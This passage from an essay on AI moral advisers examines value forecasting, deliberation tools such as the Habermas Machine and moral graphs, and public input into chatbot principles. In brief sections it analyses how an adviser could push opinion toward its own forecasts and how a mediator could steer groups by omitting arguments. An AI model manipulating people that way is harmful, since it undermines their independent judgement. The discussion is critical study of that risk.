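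Someone who uses a forecast of society's values as evidence of what is right has to believe that values tend to improve. We judge past changes by the values those changes gave us, so the fact that most people now regard the abolition of slavery as progress doesn't by itself show such a tendency. People in a society that had slowly become crueller would also see their ancestors as mistaken.

ProgressGym can't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse, because Qiu and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about which direction is better. Their score counts any resemblance to later centuries as progress. If support for army rule in Bangladesh kept rising as it did between 1996 and 2018, it would go from 39% to 71% by 2040. A system that extrapolated that trend would start promoting army rule ahead of the public. An extrapolation made in 1700, when the Atlantic slave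 trade had been growing for about two centuries, could have pointed just as strongly towards more slavery.

Abolition was progress because of the reasons for it, including what enslaved people could testify about their treatment. This weakens the case for forecasting later values. If the adviser knows which facts will turn people against silent recording, it can tell the manager those facts today and let her judge them. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the coming change is an improvement.

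Extrapolation also can't supply a moral idea that nobody has had yet. Qiu and colleagues concede this, and think new concepts have been a main force in moral progress. They suggest AI systems might help develop new ones by reasoning about moral philosophy.

Forecasts of future values are least justified when used as an authority. A company that defers to the public can say that people accept its chatbot's defaults, but it can't say that about defaults based on values predicted for 2040. Yudkowsky himself argues that a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's true wishes while that person protests. He also denies that coherent extrapolated volition would have any moral authority over people who disagreed with it. Ghenis would similarly forbid using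 forecasts to override people's stated preferences without a democratic mandate.

Yudkowsky does see a danger in letting people today veto later moral changes. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. As a compromise, he proposes letting people's distant future selves prevent things more easily than demand them, though later in the essay he doubts that this rule belongs in the machine's starting design. The rule suits a moral adviser well. A forecast that most people will come to object to stored voice recordings is a good reason to warn the manager against keeping them permanently, since she can't undo the harm later. The forecast is a much weaker reason to tell her that she must already follow the standards of 2040.

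### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

An adviser with millions of users can also move public opinion towards its own forecasts. Suppose that opposition to a practice rose from 40% to 50% for a reason that has now passed, and would otherwise stay at 50%. The adviser extrapolates the rise, forecasts 60%, and advises accordingly. If the public moves a fifth of the way towards the forecast, opposition reaches 52%. The adviser then extrapolates this new rise and forecasts 54%, and opposition moves a fifth of the way again, to 52.4%. Each rise is a fifth of the one before, so opposition settles at 52.5%.

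The result changes if the adviser looks further ahead or has more influence. An adviser forecasting two periods ahead would first predict 70% opposition. If the public moved halfway toward each forecast, opposition would rise to 60%, then 70%, then 80%, the same pace as the original trend, and every survey would seem to confirm that the trend was real.

Qiu and colleagues argue that extrapolation avoids value lock-in because it trains the system on what people's values would have been without its intervention. This is true only of data gathered before anyone used the system. Later surveys reflect the system's influence, so extrapolating from them extends that influence. This can push people along a path they wouldn't have taken, although an adviser that tracks current values can also hold them back.

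### The case for tracking

Defenders of tracking can argue that lock-in comes mainly from systems that update slowly or not at all. Tomašev and colleagues find the risk most prominent in methods that don't adapt, and in their model a fast-learning assistant barely held its user back. A company worried about lock-in might therefore gain more from releasing new models faster than from predicting how opinion will change.

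Tracking current values also makes errors easier to correct. Anyone can run a survey this month to check a value model's estimate that 55% of people object to silent recording. A forecast for 2040 may go unchecked until then, and in the meantime its makers can dismiss every contrary survey as a temporary setback.

An adviser that defers to the majority would repeat the majority's mistakes for as long as most people made them, however quickly it was updated. But an adviser can track current values without deferring to the majority. An accurate model of values in the United States in 1800 would have included those of abolitionists and enslaved people. An adviser could have passed on their arguments to anyone who asked, without having to predict that they would win.

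## Correcting the value model through deliberation

A poll on silent recording gives a guess the same weight as a careful objection. Polls also cover few questions, leave no room for discussion and depend on their exact wording, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). In deliberation, people give reasons that others can check. If an employee says recording is harmless because the tool deletes everything at the end of the day, a colleague can tell her that it keeps voices for five years. She can then change her answer or look for a better reason.

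American kidney policy shows what public deliberation can achieve. In the early 2000s, the national system for allocating kidneys considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether it was fair to older people, urgent cases and different demographic groups. A 20-year process, which included repeated public consultations with patients, doctors and others, produced a new formula that weighed ten variables. Doctors and patients' groups widely praised it.

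### Reflective equilibrium

One person can deliberate alone, and Rawls's reflective equilibrium describes how:

1. Collect considered judgements about particular cases.
2. Propose a principle that would explain them.
3. Look for cases where the principle and the judgements disagree.
4. Revise whichever of the two has less support.
5. Repeat with new cases until nothing conflicts.

No judgement or principle is immune from revision. In "Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics" (1979), the philosopher Norman Daniels called an equilibrium "narrow" if only judgements and principles have to fit together, and "wide" if they also have to fit background theories, such as an account of what people owe one another or of how institutions work.

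Suppose the manager starts by thinking that silent recording of her meeting is fine, and considers three principles:

- **Open recording:** anyone may record what people say at work.
- **Consent:** nobody may keep a record without everyone's agreement.
- **Notice:** people should know about a record if knowing would change what they say, unless telling them would help someone hide wrongdoing.

| Case | Her judgement | Open recording | Consent | Notice |
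|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague takes handwritten notes | Fine | Fine | Wrong | Fine |
| Her boss secretly records her appraisal | Wrong | Fine | Wrong | Wrong |
| An employee secretly records a threat | Fine | Fine | Wrong | Fine |
| She silently records the team meeting | Fine | Fine | Wrong | Wrong |

Consent contradicts three of her judgements. Open recording and notice contradict one each, so counting conflicts doesn't decide between those two. But she is much surer that her boss would wrong her than that her own recording is harmless, which favours notice.

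She could still defend her recording by arguing that an appraisal affects someone's pay and a team meeting doesn't. But she finds out that this factual claim is false, because the company uses the meeting summaries in performance reviews, so she gives up her judgement about the meeting. To widen the equilibrium, she would ask why notice matters, and might conclude that people are entitled to decide what they disclose to those with power over them.

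### Errors the procedure can miss

An AI adviser could help with every step, but an outdated value model would affect the starting judgements. Suppose the adviser tells the manager that most employees accept silent recording of meetings. She becomes more confident about her own recording, but comparing it with her appraisal still exposes the problem.

Now suppose the adviser also tells her that most people see nothing wrong with a boss recording an appraisal, and she believes it. All four of her judgements are now "fine", and open recording fits them all. She reaches equilibrium at the first attempt but is wrong about how her staff will react. The procedure catches an error that conflicts with something else she believes, so it can miss errors that are consistent with each other. It would also miss the problem if the adviser never raised the appraisal.

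The philosopher Richard Brandt made a general version of this objection in 1979. Making judgements consistent doesn't make them credible if they had no credibility before. Daniels's answer depends partly on requiring background theories to have some support beyond the judgements they are meant to check. An AI adviser can easily fail this requirement, because one value model may supply the typical judgements, the choice of cases and the account of how employees feel about being watched. All three would then agree because they came from the same old text.

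If the adviser says that 40% of people object but 70% now do, more reflection can't reveal the error. The manager needs a recent survey or a conversation with her staff to discover it.

### Advisers that give verdicts and advisers that ask questions

If the manager's own reasoning can correct some of an adviser's mistakes, it matters whether the adviser encourages her to reason. In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic" adviser that has no preset values and gives no verdicts. It would supply facts, clarify vague concepts, point out contradictions and possible biases, and suggest how to carry out a decision once the user has made it. It would typically ask her why she thinks something, whether that is her final reason, and whether she knows that two of her claims conflict.

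In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) defend this design with a theory of how people learn from advice. For example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case her knowledge depends on his reliability, or he can point out of the window so that she sees for herself. They call a system that works the first way an authority machine and one that works the second way an inspiration machine.

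For moral questions they prefer inspiration, for several reasons. Someone who understands why stealing from a friend is wrong can work out new cases that a memorised verdict doesn't cover. People also owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, since a community that always defers has no check on mistaken authorities. Finally, moral character needs practice, and deference could cause deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse, just as habitual use of GPS weakens people's sense of direction.

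By this standard, even Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser is an authority machine, because users may feel that their moral work is finished once they have entered their principles. Landes and colleagues add that an adviser improves people only if it strengthens their motivation to do right, so good behaviour that would stop if the adviser broke down doesn't count as improvement.

The comparison with GPS makes moral deskilling plausible, but it isn't evidence that moral advice causes it. A manager with a meeting in ten minutes may also care more about not wronging anyone today than about becoming a better person. A recommendation that comes with reasons might serve both aims, and Landes and colleagues object most strongly to verdicts without reasons. They accept that an inspiration machine can make assertions, as long as the user treats them as something to think about. That is hard to design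 for, because the user must take the machine seriously enough to engage with it but not so seriously that she simply obeys.

Inspiration has one advantage when the value model may be wrong, because even a careless remark can prompt someone to notice a real mistake. But it can't replace authority on matters of fact. The manager, for example, can't see what eight people think. An adviser could state such facts plainly and ask questions about the moral judgement that follows.

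### The Habermas Machine

A group can correct its members' judgements in ways that private reflection can't, because other people bring cases and objections that one person would miss. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for such groups.

Members of a group, usually five people, each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members, who never talk to one another directly, then criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system drafts a revised one.

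The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time over those of a trained human member who could earn a bonus for a winning statement. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time, and a further experiment showed that the criticisms themselves had improved it. The minority view, held by 29% of members on average, had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

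People's views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the larger side widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch in every five groups. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. But it seemed to rise when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

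The team then held three weekly sessions with 200 people recruited to resemble the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

On asylum, a value model built from a survey would have recorded a different majority from one built after deliberation. Which figure an adviser should use depends on what the adviser needs it for. The later figure is better evidence of what is right because it is closer to a considered judgement, but the survey is probably a better guide to what the country thinks, since everyone who hadn't taken part presumably still held their earlier views. Similarly, if eight employees spent an afternoon discussing recording, their conclusion would not reliably predict how a team that had never discussed it would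 react.

The Habermas Machine also lacks part of what makes deliberation useful, because it doesn't check facts and the assembly had no expert testimony. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed. If every member of a group wrongly believed that the software deleted recordings overnight, the machine could express that belief very well without correcting it.

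### Moral graphs

A group statement records where people agree but not how they reached their views. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted to record moral learning as well. They argue that averaging people's values discards what some have learned from experience and yields "the fat middle of wisdom".

In one study, 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, were asked how a chatbot should respond to one of three requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed each participant and wrote a "values card", a short list of what that person pays attention to when making such a choice. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what good the rule protects or about decisions the person had made. The resulting card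 might be about helping the girl find someone with more life experience to talk to, which people on either side of the debate could accept. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

GPT-4 next wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with something else. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

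The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method invented for web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value. If some people think B is wiser than A, and others think C is wiser than B, support for B also helps C. "Informed autonomy", the value that came up most often in conversations with women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. People with relevant experience had therefore gained influence without anyone choosing them as experts, though this is only one example.

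Participants liked the process, which took about 15 minutes. After seeing where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. But the researchers had told GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been judging how persuasive its story was. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A stricter test would show other people an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. The researchers also don't know whether the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. In 2024 they were training a model on a larger graph, but couldn't yet say whether users would prefer it.

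### Public input into written principles

Companies can also ask the public to help write the principles they train chatbots to follow. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and its partners invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals on Polis, a website that identifies proposals with support across groups that usually disagree. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution.

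Selecting principles for their support across groups can favor vague ones. Klingefjord and colleagues list proposals that emerged, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Everyone can accept the first, but it wouldn't help a chatbot advise the manager. When Klingefjord and colleagues repeated the method with a new sample, participants rated it below the moral graph on every reported measure of legitimacy. The comparison deserves some caution because the same researchers invented the moral graph.

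OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) avoided vague proposals by asking people about examples. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 difficult requests and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

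The 80% figure doesn't establish that the public endorses the Model Spec. The ranking model had already learned from human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons that aren't in the document. Participants also had to read English. They didn't discuss the requests with one another, so the exercise was closer to a detailed poll than to deliberation. OpenAI turned their explanations into proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the proposals expressed what they had meant.

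A later project, *CoVal* (2026), examined the reasons more closely. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI published about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had written and rated for good answers to 986 requests. One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full list of criteria for that request included a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that neither scolded nor applauded, and participants on average favoured both.

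The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. For the hiring request, it kept the legal risks, the business advantages of women leaders, a challenge to sexist stereotypes and a warning against advertising to men only. It dropped the moral objection and the neutral tone. Hitzig and colleagues say the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. A company that trained on it would miss a disagreement recorded in the full list.

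To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the whole group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, so the method, like a survey, predicts a population's preferences better than an individual's.

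### Who revises the principles

Public input changes a chatbot only if the company accepts it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and that a group from departments such as research, safety, policy and law approves the final version. Changes usually follow public complaints, problems found inside the company, new safety policies or new products. The Spec describes behaviour that OpenAI wants now or within about three months, and training can lag behind it. A chatbot could therefore keep using an outdated value model after the company had corrected its written principles.

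Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as authors. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy also advised on it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Asking Claude to comment may reveal passages that a model would misread. But an older model has already learned its makers' earlier principles, so those principles can also influence the next version through its comments.

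Anthropic also reported, in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, that it had talked with clergy, ethicists and other thinkers from over 15 religious or cross-cultural groups. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), describes one meeting with Christians from several denominations. Staff explained how their models work, and the visitors gave their views on questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Meghan Sullivan, a University of Notre Dame philosopher who attended, was impressed by how seriously the company engaged with religion.

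Others are less comfortable with these meetings. The Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude, Forgetting Us* reports that some guests received bound copies of Claude's constitution, and that several thought Anthropic had designed them to look like scripture. The anthropologist Webb Keane told the Associated Press that companies may be treating religion as a rule book. That view fits Judaism, Christianity and Islam better than traditions whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics, and it leaves out ritual and relationships in all of them.

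The report also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. But moral rules often can't be averaged. For example, Judaism and Islam forbid pork while most Christian churches allow it, and none of them holds a rule in between. A meeting where people explain their reasons can at least reveal such conflicts. However, religious leaders may not share the views of ordinary believers, and Anthropic hasn't listed the traditions it consulted, so outsiders can't tell which are missing.

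The company keeps the final decision in all these cases. That is reasonable for an early experiment, and OpenAI has grounds to reject a popular proposal that would make mass manipulation easier. But a company can't then justify its principles by saying the public chose them. Gabriel and Keeling's argument for fair processes depends on people having a real say, which is more than an invitation to comment gives them.

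### Representation, steering and false agreement

Deliberation takes time, which affects who participates. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that well-resourced groups can dominate public consultations. The Habermas Machine's training data included too few people over 65. Even if everyone attended, a mediator that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, which would unintentionally give their votes less weight. The researchers suggest showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

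A mediator can also steer a group by its choice of words. In the 2024 experiments, groups showed no sign of moving towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured. That is reassuring about crude bias, but a mediator could also influence people by leaving out an argument. Coaching people one-to-one before a discussion would create more opportunities to manipulate them. If millions of people used the same mediator, its tendencies would push every group in the same direction.

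Some critics object to the aim of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that building a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never recommended it. A dissenter who makes everyone else less certain makes a valuable contribution, but the machine's reward model would assign it no value. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement that sets out their disagreement fairly. They also concede that in very large groups, seeking approval could produce short, bland statements.

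Agreement can also make weak evidence look strong. In Condorcet's example, the majority of 101 independent people was right about 84% of the time. Suppose they first discuss the question in 25 small groups, and everyone in a group leaves with the same view, so there are only 25 independent judgements. If discussion hasn't improved those judgements, the majority is right about 69% of the time, even though people seem more united. If discussion has raised each group's chance of being right from 55% to 60%, the majority is right about 85% of the time. Deliberation therefore has to improve people's judgement noticeably just to make up for the lost independence.

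Deliberation can also make judgement worse. Slave owners could have discussed slavery at length and agreed on a statement defending it. Enslaved people would have had to take part and speak freely for the discussion to correct that error.

AI can shorten the process. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, and Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, then seeking agreement among clusters of tables. People still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This could make participation much easier, but the person represented doesn't hear the objections, so she has no chance to change her mind in response. If her representative changes its position, the change is a prediction about her, and it can be wrong in the same ways as any other value model's predictions.

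A company can use frequent surveys to track the share of people who object to silent recording, and hold a new assembly only for questions where new facts have appeared or the public is divided about the principle.

### New moral concepts

People can deliberate only with the concepts they have. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes how women at Cornell University in the 1970s compared their workplace experiences, realised how much they had in common and named the problem "sexual harassment". A survey a few years earlier couldn't have asked about sexual harassment by name, and many women would have struggled to explain what was wrong. A value model built from their answers would have lacked the concept too.

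Qiu and colleagues hope AI systems might help develop such concepts. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare this to the board game Go, where professional players improved after studying how AI programs play. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that a very capable system could add new values and arrows to a moral graph, which people would then check.

Progress so far is modest. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an "automated moral parliament", in which AI delegates for three ethical theories revise one another's answers and score the results. They tested only the scoring. On 20 questions, chatbots that had seen 40 scored examples came much closer to the scores people had chosen than chatbots that gave a single score without examples did. The examples may explain much of the improvement. A parliament of existing theories is also better suited to finding compromises between them than to producing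 an idea that none of them contains.

The comparison with Go also leaves out the difficulty of testing a new moral concept. A player can test a strange new move by seeing whether it wins, but ethics has no final score. People would have to test the concept by reflective equilibrium, asking whether it explains judgements they are confident about and helps with cases that puzzled them.

Suppose an AI system proposed that making someone's casual remarks permanently searchable is a different wrong from overhearing them or writing them down. This would explain why the manager accepts handwritten notes but resents her boss's recording. It would also imply that announcing a recording isn't enough if the file will remain searchable for years, a case the notice principle doesn't cover. Her staff could decide whether the proposal describes what bothers them. If they thought it did, the company could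 ask in its next survey how many other people agree.
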